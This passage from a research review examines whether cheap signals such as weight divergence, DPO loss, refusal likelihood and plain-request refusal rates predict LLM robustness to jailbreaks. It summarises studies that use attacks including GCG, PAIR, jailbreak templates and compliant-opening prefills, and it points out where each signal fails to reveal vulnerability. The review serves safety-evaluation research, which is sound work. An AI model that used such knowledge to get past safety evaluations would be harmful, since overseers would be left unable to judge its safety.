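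The main experiments did not test the fourth-power rate. Springer and colleagues confirmed that a few directions dominate, then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and scored how far each change in the weights lay along those directions. When they updated all the parameters, the score separated most of the damaging datasets from the benign ones, with one exception. Under LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, the score showed no clear relationship with harmfulness. Calculating the score requires the changed weights, so a team can use it to screen a checkpoint before sending it any harmful requests, but not to choose data before training.

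### Penalising divergence during training

If distance from the aligned model reduces safety, penalising that distance should protect the model. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested such a penalty in *Objective Matters*, alongside five other training objectives, using the same task data and training settings. Two of the five were ordinary SFT and DPO. The third, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), adds a term to SFT that favours safe answers over unsafe ones. The fourth, inoculation prompting, inserts explicit requests for bad behaviour into half of the training prompts, so that the model associates the behaviour with the request. The fifth, conditional fine-tuning, labels the training text with a control token, such as one for safe behaviour.

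Vennemeyer and colleagues applied these objectives to five instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They then tested the models with five fixed jailbreak prompts, including role play, a request for an encyclopedia article and translation into Zulu. Attack success rates were similar across objectives after training on 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, but diverged at 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, where vulnerability rose most steeply under SFT and DPO. They report that ORPO and the KL penalty limited the rise.

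The choice of method also affected how well the models learned the task. After training on 800,000 tokens of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an ASR of 8.7% and an accuracy of 60.0% with ORPO, compared with an ASR of 9.3% and an accuracy of 73.5% with inoculation prompting.

The paper's averages for the same Llama model, which cover all five attacks and all amounts of training, support the KL penalty much less.

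| Objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| KL penalty | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |

On mathematics, the KL penalty had the highest ASR of the six objectives, and its 95% confidence interval (9.9% to 13.1%) does not overlap with SFT's (7.3% to 9.7%). In the other three subjects, the objectives differed by at most 1.6 points, which is within the uncertainty. The averages could hide a benefit that appears only after long training, and the paper's main illustration of the benefit uses one of the five attacks. Even so, the evidence that ORPO helped on mathematics is much stronger than the evidence that the KL penalty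 did.

The penalty may have been applied to the wrong prompts. The paper's formula applies it to prompts from the new task, so a model learning mathematics is penalised for changing its answers to mathematics questions, but not directly for complying with harmful requests. The penalty was also weak, with a coefficient of 0.001. ORPO also had the advantage of training on answers labelled unsafe, although DPO did too and performed less well. Vennemeyer and colleagues do not report how far each model moved, so their study tests a way of limiting divergence, but not whether divergence predicts jailbreak robustness.

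They also asked the models questions that test for narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. Models trained with the KL penalty barely changed on these traits, while those trained with inoculation prompting changed about as much as those trained with SFT. A model can evidently stay close to its starting point on one set of questions and still become easier to jailbreak.

### The same distance, different losses

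Two aligned models can also move the same distance and lose different amounts of safety. Sabbaghi and colleagues designed a training method around this possibility. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a model's average reward. Their method, fine-tuning robust policy optimisation (FRPO), considers every model within a KL divergence of ρ from the current one and maximises the lowest average reward among them. For small distances, that lowest reward is approximately

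average reward − √(2ρ × variance of the reward)

Two models can have the same average safety reward of 0.90 but standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.20. At a divergence of 0.08 nats, the worst-case average reward is 0.88 for the first model and 0.82 for the second. The second model falls further because it has more unsafe responses for later fine-tuning to amplify, so FRPO favours models that are consistently safe over models that are only safe on average.

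Sabbaghi and colleagues gave Mistral and Qwen models safety training with either FRPO or GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They kept the divergence from the original models about equal, and both methods reached similar safety rewards. They then fine-tuned the resulting models on new tasks. Across 48 Mistral settings that varied the data, learning rate and number of trained parameters, the FRPO models kept more of their safety reward than GRPO models at a similar divergence.

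Which of two models is safer can change as their divergence grows. In a comparison on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, the GRPO models had the highest safety reward while the divergence was small, but fell behind FRPO models as it grew. Testing the models soon after later fine-tuning began would therefore have made the GRPO models look safer, although they ended up less safe.

An experiment outside safety suggests how large the effect could be. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained models on mathematics until they solved about 73% of test problems, then fine-tuned them on programming. The GRPO model's mathematics score fell to 42.3%, while the best FRPO model's fell to 64.5%. Their programming scores were nearly identical, at 62.5% and 62.4%, so the FRPO model did not keep more of its mathematical ability simply because it had learned less programming.

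These results rule out a universal threshold for safe divergence, so a team that found 0.1 nats per token harmless for one aligned model could not assume the same for another. Very large values are still informative, because helpfulness collapsed beyond about 0.3 nats per token in all the models tested. The safety reward came from fixed prompts, some of them known jailbreaks, so the experiments don't show how the models would withstand an adaptive attack.

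Within a single run, divergence may still put checkpoints in roughly the right order, since the safety reward tended to fall as divergence grew. But divergence also tends to grow as training continues, so it may reflect little more than the number of training steps. Selecting for low divergence would favour the earliest checkpoint, which has usually learned the least about the new task. To be useful, divergence would have to distinguish between checkpoints that had learned the task equally well.

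### Signals available before training starts

A team can calculate some signals from the data and the aligned model alone, before any further fine-tuning. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, studied one such signal, the similarity between the safety-training data and the data for the later task. They measured it by the angle between the model's internal representations of the examples.

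To control the safety data, they built their own aligned models from Llama-2 base models. For each later task, they chose the safety examples most similar to the task, those least similar, or a random set. After fine-tuning each model on the task, they sent it harmful requests without any jailbreak. The table shows the share of harmful responses for models trained on 5,000 safety examples and for models trained on the full set of about 7,700.

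| Model and later task | Most similar | Random | Least similar | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, general instructions | 44.67% | 41.33% | 39.67% | 32.33% |
| Llama-2-7B, summarising conversations | 39.00% | 36.67% | 35.67% | 29.67% |
| Llama-2-7B, harmful examples | 67.00% | 66.67% | 69.67% | 64.00% |
| Llama-2-13B, summarising conversations | 80.33% | 76.33% | 70.00% | 53.33% |

Hsiung and colleagues report that low similarity lowered harmfulness by up to 10.33%, which is the percentage-point difference in the last row. That figure probably overstates the protective effect, because the 13B models with the most similar data were already more harmful before the later fine-tuning, by an average of about 6 points across the four tasks. The 7B models started nearly level. They ended 3 to 5 points apart on the two benign tasks, and the order reversed on harmful examples. With roughly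 300 test requests, the standard error of such a difference would be about 4 points if the samples were independent.

The full set did better than any selection in the table, even though it included all the similar examples. For these models, the amount of safety data mattered more than avoiding similar examples.

The later fine-tuning data can also be risky because its examples resemble each other. When Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 list-format questions from one tight cluster in Alpaca, the rate of harmful responses rose from 0% to 56.33%. A hundred Alpaca examples chosen for their similarity to harmful data raised the rate to only 40.67%.

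In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) looked for simpler warning signs in the data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on six datasets and compared 13 features of the data, such as length, toxicity and vocabulary variety, with the success of three automated attacks. Six features had a statistically significant correlation with the ASR. Longer and more toxic responses were associated with greater vulnerability, and responses with more varied vocabulary were associated with less vulnerability.

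Six datasets are too few to support these conclusions. The reported significance levels match a calculation with 18 independent observations, one for each pairing of a dataset with an attack. But a dataset's features are the same for every attack, so there are only six independent observations. With six, the strongest correlation, 0.714, has a p-value of about 0.11, and no feature reaches the usual threshold of 0.05. Testing 13 features also raises the chance of a false positive. If no feature were related to robustness and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 49%.

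The correlations also depend heavily on two datasets of openly harmful material, which raised the average ASR from 18.8% to 42.5% and 61.7%. None of the other four raised it above 21.7%. A feature that ranked the six datasets at random would put the two harmful ones in the top two or bottom two places with probability 2/15, so one or two of 13 such features could be expected to do this by chance. Pandey and colleagues describe the study as exploratory, and its results are best read as suggestions for larger tests. Zhang and colleagues also found that the benign examples most likely to weaken safety tended to have longer responses, which gives one of the results some independent support.

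Filtering the data can reduce the damage but not prevent it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) examined gradient conflict, which occurs when learning from an example changes the parameters in a way that works against safety training. Reducing this conflict made the loss of safety less severe, but ordinary drift during benign fine-tuning still substantially disrupted refusals.

The same data can also affect two models very differently. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of two models on 100 mathematics problems, then rated the models' responses to harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The average rating rose from 1.24 to 3.42 for a Qwen model but only from 1.11 to 1.38 for a Llama model. No feature of the mathematics problems alone could have predicted both results.

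Signals from the data may help a team choose between datasets, but they can't rank checkpoints from one run, because those checkpoints all share the same data. Pandey and colleagues tested checkpoints every 50 steps with a quick attack on the model's numerical input. The ASR fluctuated between checkpoints with few consistent trends, while the model's internal representations changed less and less from one checkpoint to the next. A model's vulnerability can therefore still change between checkpoints when its representations barely do.

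## Training losses and the likelihood of refusal

Training loss is the easiest measurement to get, because the training program already computes it. In SFT, it is an average over every token of every training answer, and refusals may be a tiny part of those answers. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) fine-tuned a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters on 291,223 instruction examples. The loss on held-out examples fell at each of six measurements, from 1.35 to 1.20, and they kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss. That checkpoint refused only about 1% to 3% of harmful requests. After further SFT on refusals, the model refused 97.2%.

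The DPO loss should be more promising, since each pair of answers can compare a refusal with a harmful reply. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' likelihoods, so it can fall while the model becomes less likely to give either answer.

### The DPO loss and the margin

Call the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers the margin:

margin = ln p(chosen) − ln p(rejected)

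In terms of margins, the DPO loss on a pair becomes

−ln σ( β × (model's margin − reference model's margin) )

where σ is again the logistic function. Suppose training starts from the reference model, with β = 0.1, and changes one pair as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ln p(chosen) | −2 | −4 |
| ln p(rejected) | −3 | −9 |
| Margin | 1 | 5 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Probability of the chosen answer | 13.5% | 1.8% |
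| Probability of all responses outside the pair | 81.5% | 98.2% |

The loss improves because the probability of the rejected answer has fallen even more than that of the chosen one. Nearly all the probability is now on responses outside the pair, and the loss doesn't measure whether those are refusals.

Developers often log two related numbers during DPO. The reward margin is β times the growth in the margin, here 0.4. The accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer's log-probability has risen relative to the rejected one's, so this pair counts as a success. The problem would be visible in a third number, the chosen reward, which is β times the change in the chosen answer's log-probability. Here it is −0.2, which means the chosen answer has become less likely.

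Zhao and colleagues use the gradient to show why DPO may do little to raise a refusal's probability. The strength of the update on a pair is proportional to σ(−reward margin), which is 0.50 at the start, 0.40 in the example, and below 0.01 once the reward margin reaches 5. If the model reaches that margin mainly by making the harmful reply less likely, further updates on the pair barely raise the refusal's probability.

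Margin size is also a poor basis for comparing runs. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) ran DPO on Qwen3-8B with four random seeds. After 1,000 steps, the margins were 152, 348, 785 and 2,219. With β = 0.1, even a pair with the smallest of these margins has a loss below one millionth, so the loss would hardly distinguish the runs.

### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

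In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where training lowers both a preference loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers. They call displacement benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as the same refusal in other words, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as answers with the opposite meaning.

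Their main safety experiment used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests. For each unsafe prompt from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, the model wrote two answers and a judge model labelled each one as a refusal or not. A refusal always ranked above a non-refusal, and a reward model broke ties. Razin and colleagues then ran DPO on 85% of the prompts. They included no data to preserve helpfulness, so the only aim was to make the models refuse. The loss fell as intended, but so did the refusal rate on the training prompts:

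| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

Refusals fell by similar amounts on the held-out prompts. The run would have looked successful from the loss alone, even though the Llama model's refusals fell by more than half.

The ties seem to explain much of the drop in refusals. Because the models were already fairly safe, both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts, so DPO mostly trained the models to prefer one refusal to another. When Razin and colleagues trained only on these pairs, or only on pairs of two harmful answers, refusal rates dropped as they had with the full dataset.

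### Where the probability goes

Razin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a much simpler setting. They gave a model a statement, and it responded with a single token indicating whether it agreed. After a round of SFT on the chosen tokens, they trained the model with DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability, averaged over ten runs.

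| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | A variant of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "No" and "Never" |

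The probability went to other spellings of the chosen token when the two tokens had opposite meanings, but much of it could go to the opposite answer when their meanings were similar.

This happens because a model scores each token by comparing that token's vector with an internal vector computed from the text so far. DPO moves the internal vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose the token vectors lie on a line, with "Yes" at +3, "No" at −3 and "Never" at −4. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" then moves the internal vector by an amount proportional to (−3) − (−4) = +1, which is towards "Yes". DPO also adjusts the token vectors in a way that favours "No", but this may not compensate. The same can happen with any two refusals whose vectors are similar, because subtraction cancels what they share and the remaining difference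 may not point towards refusing.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes another way the probability can shift, which it calls squeezing. Both answers in the pair become less likely, and the probability concentrates on outputs that were already likely. If the most likely alternative to a refusal is a helpful reply to a harmful request, squeezing would make the model less safe.

### A score that foresees displacement

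Razin and colleagues derived a score for predicting which training pairs will cause displacement. For each answer, they add up the internal vectors that the model computes just before each of its tokens. With S₊ as the sum for the chosen answer and S₋ as the sum for the rejected one, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

CHES = S₊ · S₋ − ‖S₊‖²

A higher score means the model represents the answers more similarly. The calculation takes only one pass over the data, so a team can do it before training starts.

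To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In every model, the chosen answers' log-probability fell more for groups with higher scores and rose for the groups with the lowest scores. Two simpler measures, the number of edits separating the answers and the similarity of their final vectors, did not predict displacement.

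They then kept only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting for length because longer rejected answers tend to score higher. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusals fell again when they kept more. Training with an added SFT term, which rewards the chosen answer's own probability, prevented the drop but increased refusals less than filtering did.

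CHES predicts how much probability the chosen answers will lose, but not which responses will gain it. Razin and colleagues say that those responses are hard to characterise in general, so they studied refusals, where good and bad outcomes are easy to tell apart. A high CHES score on safety data is therefore a reason to check the refusal rate, but it has no established relationship with jailbreak resistance.

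### What later work confirmed and changed

Later theory suggests that displacement comes partly from the DPO loss itself. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the loss also follows from a weaker goal than the intended one, which penalizes departures from the reference model only on answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the optimal model under this weaker goal gives every answer in the dataset at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its original probability. The theorem describes ideal solutions, so it doesn't show how far these probabilities will fall in an actual training run.

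The problem also occurs outside DPO. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that correct answers often gained little probability, or lost some, under GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that adding an SFT term largely suppressed the decline in the probability of chosen answers in its DPO runs, though those runs did not concern refusal.

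DPO can improve safety when the chosen and rejected answers are clearly different. In *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026), the chosen answers were a Gemini model's refusals and the rejected ones were a small Llama model's own jailbroken replies. After training, the Llama model resisted 39% of attacks of a type left out of the training data, up from 6%. This fits Razin and colleagues' advice to use distinct pairs, though the model still failed against most of these attacks.

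If the loss and margin can hide displacement, one remedy is to monitor the chosen answer's probability directly. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) supports this for a different task, training agents to use software tools. Across 16 DPO configurations, a positive chosen reward was a better guide to good checkpoints than the margin or the accuracy.

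However, Menezes and colleagues report a case in which this check would also have failed. They ran DPO on an earlier version of their model, pairing good refusals with the model's own harmful replies. The accuracy reached about 1.0, the reward margin 1.03 and the chosen reward +0.85, so there was no displacement. Yet the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. With β at 0.1, a chosen reward of 0.85 means the refusals had become about 4,900 times more likely, but a refusal that started with a probability of one in a billion would still have a probability of only about five in a million. With only 16 requests, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 20%, but even that is far below what one would expect from the training metrics.

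Refusals can also fall when the preference data have nothing to do with safety. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) compared two one-billion-parameter models that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, which were ordinary web text for one and safety-related text for the other. After SFT, the models were within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. DPO on the same general preference data then cut refusals by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text model and 24.0 points in the safety-text model, a difference that none of the measurements after SFT would have revealed.

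### The likelihood of a fixed refusal

A more direct signal is the probability that the model assigns to a standard refusal. The usual form is a loss per token:

refusal loss = −(1/T) Σ ln p(token t of the refusal | prompt, earlier tokens)

where T is the number of tokens in the refusal. The model doesn't have to write anything, and no judge is necessary. Dividing by T matters when comparing refusals of different lengths, because *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points out that the unadjusted probability favours short ones.

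*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu et al., 2026) measured this loss for the sentence "I can't fulfill that request." on four sets of 100 harmless prompts, then measured how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused the same prompts when it wrote its own responses.

| Average refusal loss | Equivalent probability per token | Refusals in generated text |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | 0.30 | 6% |
| 0.89 | 0.41 | 18% |
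| 0.58 | 0.56 | 49% |
| 0.26 | 0.77 | 88% |

The refusal loss put the four sets of prompts in the right order, which is good evidence that it tracks refusal on these prompts. But the sets were designed to differ widely, so the result provides little evidence about smaller differences. The comparison also used one model on different sets of prompts, whereas a team choosing a checkpoint needs to compare models on the same prompts. The prompts were harmless and involved no jailbreak, so the comparison did not test behaviour under attack.

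The signal is weaker for individual prompts. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) compared the probability of the opening "I can't" with labelled responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On a balanced sample the AUC was 0.764, so about 76% of the time, a prompt the model refused scored higher than one it answered. The paper reports that this opening accounts for about 88% of refusals in a set of 11,000 responses, so even for this model, the measure does not cover roughly one refusal in eight.

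Differences in wording are a bigger problem when the model itself changes. If one checkpoint refuses with "I can't" and a later one with "I'm sorry, but", the later one would have a worse refusal loss even if it refused every harmful request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reduces this problem by adding up the probabilities of several refusal phrases. But its list includes "No" and "It is not accurate", which can also begin a helpful answer, so a longer list may miss fewer refusals while counting some helpful answers as refusals.

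### Tracking refusal without tracking robustness

It is fairly easy to find out that a signal doesn't track refusal at all. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, a team could have discovered that the DPO loss was misleading by sending the model a few hundred plain requests and reading the responses. A signal that tracks refusal but not robustness would pass that test, and only an attack can expose its failure. Wei and colleagues used jailbreaks to get GPT-4 to answer requests that it refused in plain form. For those requests, a refusal likelihood could have predicted every plain-form refusal correctly without indicating that the jailbreaks would work.

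The likelihood of refusal may not predict robustness even when researchers measure it under attack conditions. Zhao and colleagues measured the probability of safe answers after the beginning of a harmful one, and found that DPO made them less likely than in the original model, but also made both of their models much harder to attack with a harmful opening. A team that rejected the DPO models based on this measure would have kept the ones that were easier to jailbreak. An attack fails whenever the model gives no harmful help, even if the model doesn't produce the particular refusal being measured.

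## Refusal rates and cheap attacks on checkpoints

A refusal likelihood measures how probable a checkpoint finds a refusal sentence that researchers chose in advance. A team can instead send the checkpoint harmful requests and judge its responses, which takes about a second per request. This gives a refusal rate or, if the judge looks for harm, a harmfulness rate. These rates have the best direct evidence in their favour as predictors of jailbreak robustness, but also some of the clearest counterexamples.

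### Predicting an expensive red team

Beyer and colleagues tested whether measurements that take little compute could replace a strong automated red team. Their red team combined six attacks. Four search for prompts that work against the target model, and two supply templates or strings prepared without reference to it. Together, the attacks produced 727 candidate prompts for each of 300 harmful requests, and a request counted as broken if any candidate worked. Across 33 open models, this came to more than 7 million attempts.

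They compared the results with three proxies. The first was the harmfulness rate on plain requests, with one response to each. The second was the ASR when they supplied a compliant opening for the response. The third was an embedding-space attack, which adjusts the numbers that represent the input tokens instead of choosing different tokens. Users can't run this attack through an ordinary chat window, but it is fast because the search can follow the model's gradient directly.

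Of the three proxies, the harmfulness rate on plain requests matched the red team's ranking of the models most closely. Across six model families, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation (a correlation between ranks) of 0.94 and a Kendall correlation of 0.83. The Kendall correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, 0.83 means that the rankings agreed on about 92% of pairs. The other two proxies had Kendall correlations of 0.61 and 0.73, equivalent to agreement on about 81% and 87% of pairs.

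The harmfulness rate was much worse at predicting the size of the ASR. The rate was generally below 5%, except for models so weak that the red team succeeded on nearly every request. Among versions of Llama 3 8B, its Pearson correlation with the red team's ASR was only 0.62, where 1 would mean the points lie on a rising straight line. Both other proxies had higher Pearson correlations, although neither ranked the models better. A team choosing among checkpoints mainly needs the ranking, but it can't convert a harmfulness rate of 2% into an expected ASR.

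The six attacks together take 1,731 seconds of GPU time per request, so testing one model on 300 requests takes about 144 hours, and testing twenty checkpoints takes about 2,885 hours. Plain requests take only about five minutes per checkpoint, or 100 minutes for all twenty.

### A run of circuit-breaker training

One of Beyer and colleagues' experiments closely resembles the problem of the team with twenty checkpoints. They applied circuit-breaker training to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and stopped after different numbers of steps between 1 and 300. They then measured the resulting models, the original model and the official circuit-breaker release with the proxies and the red team. All three proxies increased roughly linearly with the red team's ASR. According to the paper's text, plain requests were significantly better than the other proxies at ranking these models, but the figure caption describes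 all three as similarly predictive, so their advantage is uncertain here.

This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. A model after one step of training is almost the original model, and a model after 300 steps should be much harder to break. If robustness grew steadily, step count would have ranked the models just as well, but Beyer and colleagues do not report that comparison. A proxy would be more useful to a team if it could distinguish between late checkpoints with similar amounts of training.

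The result also depends on the attacker. The six attacks used their recommended settings, and none was redesigned for circuit breakers, a defence that Nasr and colleagues broke completely with an adaptive attack.

### Why the correlation is so high

The harmfulness rate probably predicts jailbreak robustness partly because weak safety training affects both. If a model answers a few harmful requests without any attack, its refusals are probably easy to overcome, so an attacker who tries hundreds of prompts will succeed on most requests.

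However, the proxy and the red team also shared their 300 requests and their judges, which can inflate the correlation. Beyer and colleagues counted a success only when two judges flagged the response. With 727 attempts per request, that should prevent many false successes, but it doesn't make the proxy's errors independent of the red team's.

The range of models also made prediction easier. Some of the 33 models had been tuned for capability with little attention to safety, while others had undergone adversarial training, and almost any measure related to safety would separate these groups. Beyer and colleagues say that their results need testing on larger models and other attacks.

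### The floor effect

A harmfulness rate can't fall below zero, so as models improve, more of them score at or near zero, which is called a floor effect. Beyer and colleagues saw this when they reduced the number of requests. With fewer than 50, the embedding-space attack ranked models better than plain requests did, because many robust models had a measured harmfulness rate of exactly zero. With 50 or more, plain requests ranked them better.

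If a model responds harmfully to 1% of plain requests, the chance of seeing no harmful response at all is about 61% with 50 independent requests and 5% with 300. Seeing one failure is also a much easier goal than ranking two checkpoints. Suppose one checkpoint has a true harmfulness rate of 1% and another has 2%. The chances of each outcome are roughly as follows:

| Plain requests sent to each | Correct order | Tie | Wrong order |
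|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47% | 35% | 18% |
| 300 | 80% | 8% | 12% |

Frontier models are already well below these rates on developers' own tests. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that clearly violate the company's policies. The figure for the later Claude Opus 4.5 was 99.78%, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, called the test saturated. A model that fails on 0.22% of requests has a 52% chance of passing all of 300 requests, and a tester would need about 1,360 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Beyer and colleagues expected the number of requests needed to grow as models became more robust.

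Models that all have zero ASR on plain harmful requests can differ widely under attack. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) tested Llama-2-7B and several defended versions of it on 200 harmful requests. The table shows the ASR for the plain requests, for GCG and for PAIR, an attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request.

| Model | Plain requests | GCG | PAIR |
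|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0% | 58.0% | 11.0% |
| One defended version | 0.0% | 3.5% | 9.0% |
| Another defended version | 0.0% | 19.5% | 31% |

Both defended versions refused or safely handled every plain request, but each attack succeeded more than three times as often against the second version as against the first. PAIR also succeeded more often against the second version than against the original model, even though the original did slightly worse on plain requests, by two out of 200. The first version had a different problem that plain harmful requests could not reveal either. It complied with only 30% of the harmless but alarming-sounding requests in the XSTest benchmark, compared with 72% for the original.

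### Harmful responses behind a refusal

Beyer and colleagues drew one response per prompt with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. This misses the harmful responses that repeated sampling can produce. In one example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the greedy response to a prompt was safe, but three of 16 sampled responses were harmful.

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, proposed measuring this hidden probability directly. They define harmful reachability as the total probability of all continuations, up to a given length, that a judge would label harmful:

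H = Σ P(continuation | prompt), summed over the harmful continuations

Suppose a model begins its response to a request with a refusal 80% of the time and with "Sure" 20% of the time. If 70% of the "Sure" responses and none of the refusals go on to give harmful help, harmful reachability is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14, but greedy decoding would show only the refusal.

Nobody can add up every possible continuation, so Kapoor and colleagues use an approximation called bounded continuation analysis. Starting from the prompt, a program keeps the most probable next tokens until they cover 99% of the probability, but never more than two. It repeats this from each token it kept until the continuations are eight tokens long, which gives a tree with at most 2⁸ = 256 endings. A judge labels each ending, and the program adds the probabilities of the harmful ones. The total excludes probability on the discarded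 branches, which counts as unknown.

They applied this to 100 harmful requests, first in plain form and then with 18 jailbreak templates, keeping the highest value any template produced. They also sampled full responses to the templated versions of 30 of these requests, and counted a request as broken if any response was harmful.

| Model | ASR, plain requests, greedy | Reachability, plain requests | ASR, 18 templates | Reachability, 18 templates |
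|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 | 100% | 0.782 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 | 76.7% | 0.144 |

On plain requests, all four models had a greedy ASR of zero, but Mistral-7B had about 50 times as much hidden harmful probability as either Qwen model. This is a serious objection to measuring refusal rates with one greedy response per request. It is a weaker objection to refusal rates in general, because a team could detect a probability as high as 0.211 by sampling ten or twenty responses to each request.

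The last column shows that, under the templates, Mistral-7B had lower harmful reachability than Qwen2.5-7B, 0.782 compared with 0.907. Plain requests had put the two models in the opposite order, so even a much more sensitive measurement on plain requests misranked them for an attacker who uses templates. A plain request tests how firmly a model refuses that request, while a template can change how the model interprets it, and the templates seem to have affected the two Qwen models far more. Llama-3.1-8B was lowest in both conditions. Four models are enough to show that reversals happen, but too few to estimate how often.

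Judge errors may partly explain the 100% ASR for three models. Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 responses for each combination of request and template, so each request had 1,800 chances to be wrongly judged a success.

Bounded continuation analysis mostly measures how likely a model is to start complying, because eight tokens are enough for a compliant opening but seldom for any harmful content. It can also miss unlikely openings. If a model gives the first token of its refusal a probability of 0.995, that token alone reaches the 99% cutoff and the program discards every alternative. The analysis would then miss a harmful opening with a probability of 0.005, although someone who sampled 1,000 responses could expect to see it about five times.

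The measure is better at choosing prompts within a model. Across 540 request-template combinations, its Spearman correlation with the share of harmful responses was between 0.53 and 0.73, depending on the model. Choosing the template with the highest reachability for each request gave a success rate 2.6 to 7.4 times that of a randomly chosen template. A red team could use this to decide where to focus its effort on a checkpoint it has already selected.

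Even there, high reachability doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. Kapoor and colleagues used reachability to guide an automated search for jailbreaks against a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model. The search found at least one working prompt in 73.3% of runs, but the prompt with the highest reachability worked in only 31.7%. When a judge read the responses and made the final choice, the success rate returned to 73.3%. Apparently, a compliant opening often led to an answer that the judge did not consider a full success.

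### Copying refusals without copying robustness

Two models trained in different ways can also learn to refuse plain requests about equally often. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), Meade, Patel and Reddy compared models whose only safety training was SFT with models that also had preference training, such as RLHF or DPO. They measured harmful responses to plain requests on five benchmarks. They then ran GCG against each model on 25 requests and recorded how much the ASR rose.

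Their most instructive model was a Llama-2-7B base model that they fine-tuned on responses written by Llama-2-7B-Chat, to see whether it would acquire the chat model's robustness as well as its style. It learned to refuse, and on plain requests its average rate of harmful responses was lower than that of Starling-7B-β, a model with preference training. But after 100 steps of GCG, the ASR of the SFT-only models they tracked had risen by 40 percentage points or more, while the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β had not risen.

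The imitation model had the same base model as Llama-2-7B-Chat and had learned from its answers, so a team that compared the two by refusal rate would have missed most of the difference in robustness. It is much less clear that preference training caused the difference. To test this, Meade and colleagues trained two models from the same 1.3-billion-parameter base model on the same dataset, one with SFT and the other with DPO. GCG broke both equally fast. Meade and colleagues suggest that the model may have been too small or the data insufficient for DPO to work well. Alternatively, the robust models may have benefited from things other than the training algorithm, since several had also been through extensive human red teaming.

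By contrast, Tulu 3 was more robust after SFT than after DPO in Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests, so a team can't assume that preference training adds robustness that the refusal rate misses. Comparing refusal rates across training stages is still risky, because the same rate may correspond to different levels of robustness before and after a change of method.

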